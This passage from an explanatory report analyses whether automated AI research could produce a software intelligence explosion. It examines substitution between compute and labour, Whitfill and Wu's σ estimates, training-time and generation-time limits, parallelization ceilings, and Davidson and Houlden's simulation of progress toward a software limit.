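Suppose that agents can reach 60% of the apples and a company buys enough agent time for aN to equal 2. The agents then pick 52% of all the apples. Spending the same amount again gets only another 7%, and the 40% that agents can't reach stay out of reach however much the company spends. One agent can therefore be worth as much as one person, while two agents are worth much less than two people. The company does best to use agents first and return to human researchers when more agent time adds little.

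A new generation of AI that can make harder improvements starts the process again. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect each generation to produce a one-time jump in progress, whereas in most other models better AI speeds up research permanently. The jumps may be hard to see in practice because companies release AI models so often and human discoveries give agents new things to improve.

Their evidence comes from early 2026 and before. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent look for ways to speed up the training of a small language model. Over about two days it tried some 700 changes and found around 20 that worked, for a total improvement of about 11%. Karpathy had missed these gains, which were real, but many came from small adjustments to existing settings. In a public competition to train a similar model as fast as possible, people contributed deeper ideas, such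 as Muon, a new method of updating a model during training, which cut the time by 21%. Two of the patches from AI systems saved about 1% each.

This comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because Muon dates from October 2024, when the competition was young and large gains were easier to find. Cunningham and Shetty are also unsure how much agents could achieve at the time. They value an agent's improvements at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another. Both figures are probably out of date, but the pattern Cunningham and Shetty describe doesn't depend on the exact number.

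For the loop to sustain itself without people, each generation of agents has to improve the next by more than the last one did. In terms of time horizons, each doubling has to let agents find enough improvements to more than double the next generation's horizon. This depends on how many undiscovered improvements are only slightly too hard for the current agents. If there are many, the agents can keep improving, but if the next useful idea is far too hard for them, they have to wait for a person to find it.

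Tadepalli's main criticism is that the apple-picking model treats AI labour as abundant and so ignores efficiency. With Tadepalli's numbers, a shortage of copies is the more likely obstacle, and making them cheaper to run matters most. But if Cunningham and Shetty are right, companies already have plenty of copies, and cheaper ones would mostly search branches that others have picked. An r_E above 1 would then be a poor guide to whether progress accelerates.

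In a note published by METR (2026), two economists who helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* call the link from better AI to faster research the most uncertain relationship in their model and describe their choice of numbers as very loose. The paper's rough calculation suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but is getting stronger. Repeated trials could reduce the uncertainty. If researchers gave the same agents a second and third budget to improve a program they had already worked on, the gains would show how quickly extra AI labour loses its value. Repeating the test with each new model would show how much of that value the ability to do longer tasks restores.

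## Would fixed hardware for experiments hold the loop back?

AI research is largely experimental. Researchers can seldom tell from theory alone whether a change to a training method will help, so they train one model with the change and one without it, then compare the two. Automated researchers would need to do the same, and their experiments would share a fixed stock of chips with the researchers themselves. Even if better software allowed a thousand times as many copies to run, they could still have to wait for hardware to test their ideas.

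### Copies and experiments on the same chips

Experiments already take much more compute than the final training runs that produce a company's public models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, and similar estimates for Chinese companies.

The share of research compute that goes to running AI researchers is growing quickly. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of a model released that July, the share used to run coding models inside the company grew 100-fold in six months. It must have started at 1% or less, so almost all of the hardware was then used for other work. OpenAI doesn't give the current share.

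Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI also reached a record in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. By then the company had more compute and was using coding agents more widely, so the record doesn't show what more agents could have achieved on the same hardware.

### When researchers multiply and experiments don't

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply one to AI research. Research effort, F, depends on the compute available for experiments, K, and on research labour, L:

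F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ (gamma) sets how much experiments matter relative to labour. Here σ measures how easily labour can replace experiments, whereas in Tadepalli's model it measured how easily work on some tasks can replace work on others. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ).

Suppose K and L both start at 1 and have equal weight. The company then multiplies its researchers while its compute for experiments stays fixed. The table shows research effort as a multiple of its starting value.

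| σ | 100 times the researchers | 10,000 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | No limit |

As in Tadepalli's model, a σ below 1 puts a ceiling on research effort. When σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for the shortage of hardware, for example by choosing experiments more carefully.

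Whitfill and Wu replace labour alone with this research effort in the Jones equation. If σ is above 1, the loop accelerates when r is above 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, acceleration requires r × (1−γ) to be above 1. If σ is below 1, the loop may speed up for a while, but effort eventually approaches its ceiling. Lasting acceleration then requires β to be below zero, meaning improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a human staff of constant size could then produce an explosion without any help from AI.

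Even at a σ of 1, the effect on r depends heavily on γ. Davidson and Houlden's halving of r, described earlier, corresponds to a σ of 1 and a γ of one half. With the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill gave to compute at OpenAI, r would be divided by three, and their highest central estimate, 1.89 for language models, would drop to 0.63.

A company could ease the bottleneck by moving chips from copies to experiments. If it starts with an even split, σ is 0.5, and its copies become 100 times more efficient, then by the same formula it would do best to keep only 9% of its chips for copies. Research effort then rises 3.3-fold instead of twofold, and its ceiling rises from 2 to 4 times the starting level. If σ were 2, the company would do best to move chips the other way and run copies on 99% of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves this choice to future research,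 but the calculation suggests that moving chips can raise the ceiling without removing it.

### What four companies bought

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how four AI companies' use of compute and labour changed with prices. Their 27 observations, each for one company in one year, cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024.

Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that wants to keep its costs down should respond by buying more compute per employee, and the size of the response depends on σ:

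ln(K ÷ H) = σ · ln(w ÷ p) + constant

Here H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. The best fit has a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so each 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages was associated with about 2.6% more compute per employee. That would make researchers and compute good substitutes.

This version treats a unit of compute as equally useful whatever the size of the company's models. But a company that trains larger models may also need larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

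E = x × compute for research ÷ compute for training

The factor x accounts for learning from smaller runs. If researchers can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth the size of a frontier training run as from the full run, x is 1,000. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

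The results differ because one version uses the price of a single calculation and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. A calculation became much cheaper relative to wages, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive because training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. In both versions, the companies shifted their spending towards compute. A company that spends more of its budget on something is probably using it to replace other things if the price has fallen, but probably can't do without it if the price has risen.

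Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations with different data and methods.

| Version of the analysis | σ for compute | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

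They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the first estimate drops below 1 with different compute prices. It is only about one standard error below 1, and with equal weights it would put the ceiling at more than 300 times the starting effort. Still, the case for substitutes depends partly on how one measures the price of compute.

The data on research compute are the weakest part of Whitfill and Wu's analysis. They had no direct figures, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's later estimate for the same company and year implies about nine times as much compute for research as for training, though the two sources may define these categories differently. One commenter calculated that Whitfill and Wu's method puts OpenAI's research compute at around $30 million,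 when the company had spent at least $1 billion in 2024.

An error of constant size wouldn't affect σ, because the constant in the equation would absorb it. A ratio that changed over the years could affect σ a lot, especially in the second version. A fixed ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this assumption could make their second estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts the same training figures on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the second version fits the data almost perfectly.

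The method also assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and compute. Another commenter doubted this because fast-growing companies may not be able to hire as many good researchers as they want, and large buyers of chips may get discounts that don't show up in rental prices.

There is some reason to doubt the first version even if the data are sound. If it were right, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero. Both versions could be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

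### Do efficiency gains make experiments cheaper?

The formula holds the number of experiments fixed because the hardware is fixed. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson objects that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, researchers can train twice as many test models of the same capability on the same chips.

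Suppose a company can run 100 experiments a month, each using 1% as much compute as its largest training run. If training efficiency doubles and the old test models are still good enough, each experiment needs half as much compute, so the company can run 200 a month. If the same gains also let it run twice as many copies of its AI researchers, labour and experiments both double, and so does research effort, whatever the value of σ. The loop once again accelerates if r is above 1. When a commenter put this argument to Whitfill and Wu, they accepted it for the version of their model that uses compute.

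Efficiency gains don't let the company run more experiments if those experiments have to be near-frontier in scale. The company will probably use its more efficient methods to train a more capable system with the same compute as before. If a useful test still needs 1% of that compute, the company can still run only 100 a month. As Chan and colleagues point out, the efficiency gain applies equally to research and training, so it cancels out.

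The company could instead stop making its largest system more capable for a while. It would then need half as much compute to train each new version, and could run 200 experiments at 1% of the new size. The number of copies could grow, but they wouldn't learn to do any new tasks, which would be a serious loss if people still do part of AI research and a small one if the copies can already do all of it.

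The efficiency of running experiments and the efficiency of running copies may also improve at different rates. Most experiments involve training models, whereas running copies depends on inference efficiency. If σ is below 1, the slower of the two limits research effort, so both need a return above 1 for acceleration to last. Gains in training efficiency that appear only in large runs wouldn't reduce the compute needed for small experiments.

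So the answer depends largely on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Davidson doubts that they do, because software progress didn't slow down over the past decade even though training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, leaving room for fewer near-frontier experiments. This is good evidence against a σ of zero, at which fewer experiments would have meant slower progress. It is weaker evidence about a σ of 0.7 or 0.8, since companies were hiring many more researchers, who could have made up for some of the lost experiments.

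Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed on whether small experiments can predict results at larger scales. Researchers can already use very small training runs to predict how much a model's performance will improve with scale, and more research could improve these predictions. But researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works as frontier models get larger. This problem might be less severe on fixed hardware than it has been, because the largest training run would stop growing in compute and researchers would no longer need to predict results at a new, larger scale every year.

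Fixed hardware could also change what researchers look for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have found so many improvements favouring large training runs because they expected more compute every year. Researchers who expected no more hardware would have a reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as many academic researchers do now. Those methods would also take less compute to test.

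### Getting more out of each experiment

Before Whitfill and Wu's estimates, the debate relied on values of σ from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing, and argued that a bottleneck that strong would end a software intelligence explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought gives a range of economic estimates equivalent to a σ between about 0.45 and 0.87. With equal weights, those values cap progress at about 2 to 100 times today's pace.

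Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research. The economic studies typically cover periods when the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, while automation could change it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to make better use of the input they have most of. A factory might need years to reorganise, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might need only days or weeks.

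The studies also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. More capable researchers could have better ideas, design more informative experiments, stop unpromising ones early, and rewrite code so that each experiment uses less compute. A washing-machine factory has fewer such opportunities, and it has no real equivalent of testing an idea on a small model first.

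Some improvements hardly need large experiments. Researchers can build better tools for an existing model to use, or have it produce training data for its successor. Davidson argues that a shortage of compute stops the loop only if it blocks every such way of improving AI, since researchers will choose whichever one makes the best use of abundant labour.

Davidson imagines an extreme case with enough AI researchers to carry out a neural network's calculations in their heads, which would make experiments unnecessary. So labour can replace compute in principle, but this wouldn't help a company with fixed hardware, because the researchers run on the same chips and reasoning through a calculation would take far more compute than running it.

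The other methods could help a lot, but most of them raise the ceiling only once. Suppose researchers learn to get the same information from experiments a tenth of the size. They can then run ten times as many, so x rises tenfold in Whitfill and Wu's second version. If x then stays constant, the ceiling is ten times higher but still there. To remove it, experiments would have to keep getting smaller relative to the largest training run, or researchers would have to keep finding ways to do without them.

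Davidson bases his estimate of σ mainly on his judgement of how high the ceiling is. He finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat doubts that the limit is even as low as 30-fold. A ceiling above 30 implies a σ of at least about 0.83, so he settles on a range from about 0.83 to 1.

One commenter thought history supports an even higher σ. Over 13 years, the compute available for AI experiments had grown by around eight orders of magnitude, and research labour by three or four at most. If σ were well below 1, labour should have become so scarce relative to compute that more chips were almost useless, but companies were buying as many as they could. Davidson found this persuasive for compute, but less so for near-frontier experiments, because the number of those experiments had changed much less.

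The same commenter also imagined a company with OpenAI's hardware whose researchers think ten times more slowly, and whose best researchers are only as good as OpenAI's median one. This company would surely make much slower progress. If going from its researchers to today's speeds up progress so much, it would be an odd coincidence if further improvement barely helped. Davidson considers this probably the best argument against the near-frontier version. A defender of that version could answer that the slower company wouldn't be short of compute, whereas real AI researchers already ask for more.

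Davidson concludes that a shortage of compute probably wouldn't stop the loop in its early stages, when AI has increased research labour 10- to 1,000-fold, but could well stop it later. The formula only partly supports this. With a thousand times as many researchers, research effort rises about 32-fold if σ is 1 and about 10-fold if σ is 0.83. The loop might also skip the early stages. Starting with 20 million automated researchers, as in the earlier examples, would multiply a staff of 2,000 by ten thousand on the first day. If σ is 0.83, research effort would then start at 15 times its previous level and could only about double again before reaching the ceiling. If the first system is expensive to run, the workforce starts much smaller and research effort starts further below the ceiling.

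Davidson estimates a 10 to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite these limits. He defines such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on fixed hardware, and calls his numbers very tentative. In the METR note mentioned earlier, Whitfill and Cunningham write that the evidence for bottlenecks such as experiments is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

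### What companies could measure

AI companies could learn much more from their own research. The trial that Ho and Whitfill proposed would vary only compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to randomise labour as well, but expect this to be expensive. Using AI agents as the extra labour would be cheaper and closer to what happens in the loop, since a company could give one team ten times as many agents as another while giving both the same compute for experiments.

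Companies could also, at even lower cost, ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice of both. They would learn from the answers how much each input matters now, but little about σ. If researchers and compute have equal weights, doubling the researchers alone raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5, 41% if it is 1 and 46% if it is 2, and few managers could tell those apart. Asking about a tenfold increase in researchers would be more informative, because research effort would rise to 1.8, 3.2 or 4.3 times its current level for the same values of σ.

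Companies would also need to find out whether experiments have to grow with the largest models. For each improvement they adopted, they could compare the size of the smallest experiment that correctly predicted its benefit with the size of the largest training run at the time. If the ratio of experiment size to training run size has fallen steadily, researchers have learned to do more with relatively small experiments. If it has stayed the same, Whitfill and Wu's second version is closer to the truth, and efficiency gains alone won't remove the bottleneck. The records would have to include improvements that looked good in small runs but failed in large ones, because a list of successes would make small experiments seem more reliable than they are.

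## How do training time and limits on parallel work change the result?

In the Jones equation, every improvement takes effect as soon as researchers find it. At a real company, researchers collect a batch of improvements, train a new system with them, test it and then replace the old copies. The equation also sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. These simplifications have little effect on the result while efficiency doubles every few months, but a large effect once the equation predicts a doubling every few days.

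### Why infinite growth needs ever-shorter rounds

Ord uses the term "generation time" for how long one pass through the loop takes. It could be seconds when AI systems redesign the software tools around a model, months when they improve the main training method, and decades when they develop a new way of making chips.

Suppose efficiency starts at 1 and each round adds the square of the current efficiency. This corresponds to the Jones equation with λ at 1 and β at 0, so researchers never duplicate each other's work and improvements never get harder to find. If the first round takes three months, the timing of later gains depends on how long the later rounds take.

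| Rounds finished | Efficiency | Months passed if every round takes three months | Months passed if each round takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 42 | 9 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 1,806 | 12 | 5.63 |
| 5 | 3.3 million | 15 | 5.81 |

In the continuous equation, efficiency becomes infinite after three months, by which time the first round has only doubled it. If every round takes the same amount of time, efficiency still grows very fast but is finite on every date. If each round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into six months, and efficiency would pass any finite level even if each round added only 1 to it.

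Ord proves a general version of this result. Efficiency reaches infinity at a definite date if and only if the lengths of successive rounds add up to a finite total and the efficiency gains add up to an infinite one. If the lengths have no finite total, only finitely many rounds can end before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. If the gains have a finite total, efficiency stays finite even after infinitely many rounds. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds end by a definite date, and efficiency has passed every finite level by then.

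An endless series of rounds fits into a finite time only if the rounds shorten fast enough. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a month, and so on, add up to two months, and Solomonoff's doubling times shrink in this way. If the rounds instead last 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a month, they still shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit.

Growth can therefore be faster than any exponential without having a vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve reaches infinity. The Jones equation doesn't show this distinction, because any growth rate that keeps rising in it leads to an asymptote. In Ord's counterexample, dA/dt = A·ln A, the growth rate rises forever but A stays finite on every date. Such cases are rare among continuous equations, but with rounds of fixed length, all growth faster than exponential is of this kind. For example, if AI capability grew 10% in one month, 20%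 in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on, it would outpace any exponential but never reach infinity.

Ord uses r for a different quantity, the power of A in the equation dA/dt = kA^r. In the Jones equation, that power is 1 + λ − β, whereas the returns to research effort are λ/β. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, so the threshold is the same, but other values don't match. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.505, the returns to research effort are 1.39 and Ord's r is about 1.2.

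Fixed rounds also slow the loop with these more realistic values. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the continuous equation reaches infinity after just under 36 months. If the company instead upgrades its copies only once every three months, the research workforce stays constant within each round. Applying the Jones equation one round at a time then gives a 3,500-fold gain after 36 months. The company passes 17 doublings between months 42 and 45, compared with month 32 in the continuous version.

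In this calculation, if r is above 1, each round brings more doublings than the last, but never more than r times as many. If r is below 1, each round brings fewer. The threshold is therefore still r = 1 when rounds have a fixed length, but above it growth keeps accelerating and stays finite instead of approaching an asymptote.

Ord considers it very unlikely that developers could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. The quickest loops, such as an agent redesigning its own tools, affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research and would probably run out of gains if the model itself stayed the same. Ord therefore suggests that growth would accelerate while rounds get shorter, then settle into a steady exponential at machine speed once they can't get much shorter. The second phase assumes that each round multiplies efficiency by the same factor, which under the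 Jones equation would happen only if r were 1.

The loop can still be fast under these limits. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year. Nobody can use the theorem to predict from a few years of data whether growth will reach an asymptote, because its conditions concern the whole future path. Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether rounds are getting shorter.

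### Spending efficiency on shorter training runs

For the most powerful systems, training is likely to set the minimum length of a round. In early 2025, a frontier training run took about three months, and one to two years passed between frontier models, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Training was a small part of the round, but it becomes the largest part if research speeds up enough and training doesn't. For example, if a round consists of 12 months of research and three months of training, making research ten times faster shortens it from 15 months to 4.2. The round is then only about 3.6 times faster, and training takes up 71% of it.

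A company can avoid this by using part of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs instead of improving models. In an example from Forethought, training efficiency rises 30-fold. The company cuts its training runs to a third of their length, which leaves a tenfold gain for improving the system. A two-month run would then take about 20 days.

Having to shorten training runs slows acceleration but doesn't stop it. On Forethought's central assumptions, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To complete the whole round twice as fast, the company also has to halve its training time, which takes one more doubling of software. The pace therefore doubles after about six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In a much more explosive case, where one doubling of software would otherwise double the pace, retraining raises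 the requirement to two doublings.

The calculation assumes that research and training alternate. In practice they overlap, which would shorten the delay. The calculation also assumes that a run with half the computation takes half the time, which is true only if the company can spread the smaller run across as many chips as the larger one. If it can't, retraining could slow the loop much more.

Forethought gets longer delays from a simple spreadsheet model. The model starts when AI has just automated all of AI research, after a training run of 100 days, with software progress already about ten times faster than in early 2025. The company then uses half of its training compute for research and half to keep training the system. In the comparison without retraining, all the compute goes to research and every improvement takes effect at once. The table shows the number of months until software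 efficiency reaches infinity.

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the process take about twice as long if the first run took 30 days, and over three times as long if it took 100 days. The 20% figure is lower because it assumes that companies have already been shortening their runs as progress sped up, while the spreadsheet assumes that research suddenly speeds up and training takes as long as before. The delay therefore depends partly on how much warning companies get before full automation.

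Even the longer delays could be too short. In the spreadsheet, new training adds to the existing system, so the company never has to retrain from scratch. Efficiency also reaches infinity in every case, so the model must allow rounds of improvement to get shorter without limit. By Ord's theorem, a minimum round length of even one day would prevent efficiency from reaching infinity, though a loop with one-day rounds could still produce very large gains.

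Some improvements don't require a new training run. Developers can write better instructions for a model, give it better tools, or coordinate several copies as an agent. They can also fine-tune the model, which means giving it a short period of extra training. Quantization stores the numbers in a model less precisely, so each copy needs fewer computing resources and more copies can run. Forethought cites an analysis in which individual improvements made after the main training run often helped as much in particular areas as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and occasionally as much as increasing it about 100-fold.

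Forethought thinks such gains could let the loop run very fast without retraining from scratch, but it is unclear how long they would last. Ord's objection to the quickest loops applies here too, because researchers may soon run out of ways to improve the software around an unchanged model. A plausible middle case is that quick gains occur between training runs, and each new model creates opportunities for more.

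Researchers have already shown on a small scale that training times can fall very quickly. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the public competition behind the Muon example given earlier, METR (2026) counted 77 successive records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. These cut the time needed to reach the same performance from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain that went entirely into shorter runs. New records took more than a week on average, so finding and testing ideas took far longer than training. At a frontier company, a single run can take months, and the company can't try hundreds of variations at full size.

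### Feedback from one development cycle to the next

Burtsev builds the delay into the equation. Research in this model speeds up only when an earlier improvement has reached a working successor system. Burtsev's full formula for the reproduction number, R, is:

R = share of the gain that reaches the successor × potential gain in research productivity ÷ rise in difficulty

The first factor, the share of the potential gain that reaches the next system, is not in the Jones equation. An improvement may fail its tests, wait for a person to review it, or conflict with other changes. If the returns to research effort are 1.39 but only 70% of the potential gain reaches the next system, R is 0.97 and the loop fades. Better testing and faster integration could therefore raise a company's R above 1 even if its AI researchers were no better at finding ideas.

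The delay itself doesn't move the threshold. It limits how fast a gain can amplify once R is above 1. If τ (tau) is the length of the delay, a small lead over the expected path can grow at a rate of at most:

ln(R) ÷ τ

Burtsev measures progress on a logarithmic scale, so the lead can be expressed in doublings of efficiency. If R is 1.39 and the delay is six months, a lead of one doubling takes at least 12.6 months to grow to two doublings, however many researchers the company has. Halving the delay would halve that time. This agrees with the calculation for three-month rounds, in which each round could bring at most r times as many doublings as the one before.

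A delay limits how often gains can build on each other, but a single round of gains can still be very large. In Burtsev's most extreme scenario, the delay is half a year, and AI goes from broadly human-level ability to far beyond it in 0.45 years, which is shorter than the delay. Without feedback, the same step takes 72 years. Burtsev chose the strength of feedback and both ability levels for illustration, so these times aren't forecasts.

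The threshold can also depend on what companies learn from each other. Suppose R is 0.7 inside each of two companies, so neither could sustain acceleration alone. If each company's improvements also contribute 0.4 to the other, through published research or shared tools, the combined R is 1.1 and the two can accelerate together. Measuring R at only one company could therefore miss an industry-wide feedback loop.

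Cunningham and colleagues apply a closely related threshold to successive models. By their very rough calibration, Anthropic would meet the threshold if adopting Claude Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive than it was with Opus 4.7. The 15% refers to total research output. The time saved on the work people do would have to be greater, because labour is only one input to research. The test compares one generation with the next, which is closer to how the loop works than a long-run average.

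### How many researchers can work at once?

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds it implausible that extra researchers could speed up progress without limit. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, carry out and test improvements, probably several times over.

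A λ below 1 only partly deals with this problem, because the benefit of adding researchers shrinks but never reaches zero. Trammell instead puts a ceiling on how much research can usefully happen at once. The ceiling depends on parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods people or AI systems use to divide up work and combine the results, such as software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Effective research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the number of researchers or this technology.

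AI research runs into this limit in two ways. First, many calculations in an experiment have to wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but they don't necessarily make any one experiment finish sooner. Trammell gives faster chips as an example of a remedy, but a company with fixed hardware can't get them. Its software would have to reduce the number of steps that must happen in order, and a gain in training efficiency doesn't always do that.

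Coordination is the other difficulty. A million researchers each need useful work, and they have to learn from each other's results. AI copies have some advantages over people here, because a new copy starts with everything the others know, and copies can share code and experimental records without years of education. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. But copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so at present they are less varied than a human team of the same size. Better training methods could eventually reverse that.

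What the ceiling does to the loop depends on how fast it rises. A simple way to add it to the Jones equation is to suppose that one percent more efficiency raises the ceiling by p percent. Once the ceiling limits research, the growth rate changes in proportion to A^(pλ−β) instead of A^(λ−β). The loop accelerates only if p is above 1/r. This gives four cases:

| How fast the ceiling rises | Result if r is 1.39 |
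|---|---|
| p of 1 or more | The loop accelerates as before |
| p between 0.72 and 1 | The loop still accelerates, but more slowly |
| p of exactly 0.72 | Growth is faster than before automation but no longer accelerates |
| p below 0.72 | The loop fades |

The first three cases correspond to Trammell's. Even a modest shortfall can greatly delay acceleration. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.505, the pace of progress normally doubles after about five doublings of efficiency, but if p is 0.8, it takes about 18.

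We can learn little about p from historical estimates of r, because Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers usually held progress back in the past, so the limit on parallel work had little effect on the data. An r below 1 still implies that the loop fades, since a limit on parallel work can't strengthen it, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to show that the loop won't fade. Trammell still expects automation to produce a technological explosion, but considers the usual evidence incomplete, especially about when it would happen. AI systems with better judgement might also speed up research, even if adding more copies didn't.

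*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* credits Trammell with another way to model the difficulty of working in parallel. The growth rate of technology rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, S:

growth rate = θ · ln(S)

In this formula, θ (theta) is a constant. Going from 2,000 researchers to 20 million makes progress only 2.2 times faster, compared with about 630 times faster in the Jones equation with λ at 0.7. If S rises in proportion to efficiency, then efficiency grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity in a finite time, as in Ord's counterexample.

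That version leaves out the rising difficulty of finding improvements. When this is included, the loop always fades eventually, because the logarithm of A ends up growing more slowly than any power of A. A loop that starts with 20 million copies fades from the first day unless β is below about 0.06, far less than the 0.25 that Davidson and Houlden use. The same loop could accelerate under the Jones equation. The outcome therefore depends on how the benefit of extra researchers declines when there are more of them than any research field has ever had.

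Trammell proposes measuring that decline by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. At some point, extra agents would mostly duplicate each other's work. Researchers could then improve the agents' coordination tools and estimate how quickly the ceiling can rise from how far that point moved. The experiment would be cheap because each run would take under two minutes, but researchers would learn more about coordination than about the months of sequential calculation in a frontier training run.

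## How far could progress run before it hits limits?

Software that runs on a fixed stock of chips can't improve forever. The chips can run only a finite number of programs, one of which must be the best, and no program would let a pocket calculator do the work of a leading scientist. The Jones equation with a constant r has no such limit. For the equation to include one, r must fall below 1 at some point and reach zero by the time the software is as good as it can get.

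Whether a company's loop accelerates at first doesn't determine how much the company gains before reaching the limit. If its software is within a factor of ten of the limit when full automation arrives, the loop could run through only a little more than three doublings, even with an r of 2. With ten orders of magnitude of room, a loop that slows from the start could gain far more, though each doubling would take longer than the last.

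### A simulation with a ceiling

Davidson and Houlden simulate software progress from the day of full automation, with hardware fixed from then on. They run the simulation many times, drawing four inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Orders of magnitude between the software and its limit | 6 | 11 | 16 |
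| p: doublings of the pace from an instant doubling of research labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The range for the initial speed-up is deliberately cautious. Five AI researchers answered a survey about the effect of 900 times as much research labour. Their answers implied 10 times faster software progress when they estimated the total speed-up, and 28 times faster when they estimated each source of it separately.

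Effective compute (training compute multiplied by training efficiency) has recently risen about tenfold a year, so each order of magnitude in the third row equals about a year of overall AI progress. That leaves 6 to 16 years' worth of progress at the recent rate before the limit.

In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with each doubling, as in the earlier adjustment for progress before full automation, and reaches zero at the limit. An accelerating loop therefore starts to slow down after covering 1 − 1/r of the distance to the limit, counted in doublings. That is a sixth of the way if r starts at 1.2, 58% if it starts at 2.4 and 72% if it starts at 3.6. Davidson and Houlden have no direct evidence for this pattern, and say that returns could collapse much later or much earlier, perhaps because further gains require enormous experiments.

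### Two runs by hand

The simulation counts an improvement as one doubling of software if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months by this measure, and that it accounts for half of AI progress. A year of overall progress is then worth eight doublings, which puts the middle estimate of the limit 88 doublings away. After each doubling, the next one takes:

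last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

This example uses the middle value for everything except r, which starts at 1.2. The initial speed-up cuts the doubling time from three months to 11.4 days. The exponent is −0.05, so the second doubling takes 11.0 days. r then drops by 1.2/88, to 1.186, and the calculation repeats. After 15 doublings, a little under five months in, r has fallen below 1 and a doubling takes 8.6 days. The doublings then get longer, and by the ninth month they take as long as they did at the start. About 35 doublings occur in the year, equivalent to 4.4 years of overall AI progress. A constant pace of eight times the old one would have produced 32, so nearly all of the gain in this run comes from the initial speed-up.

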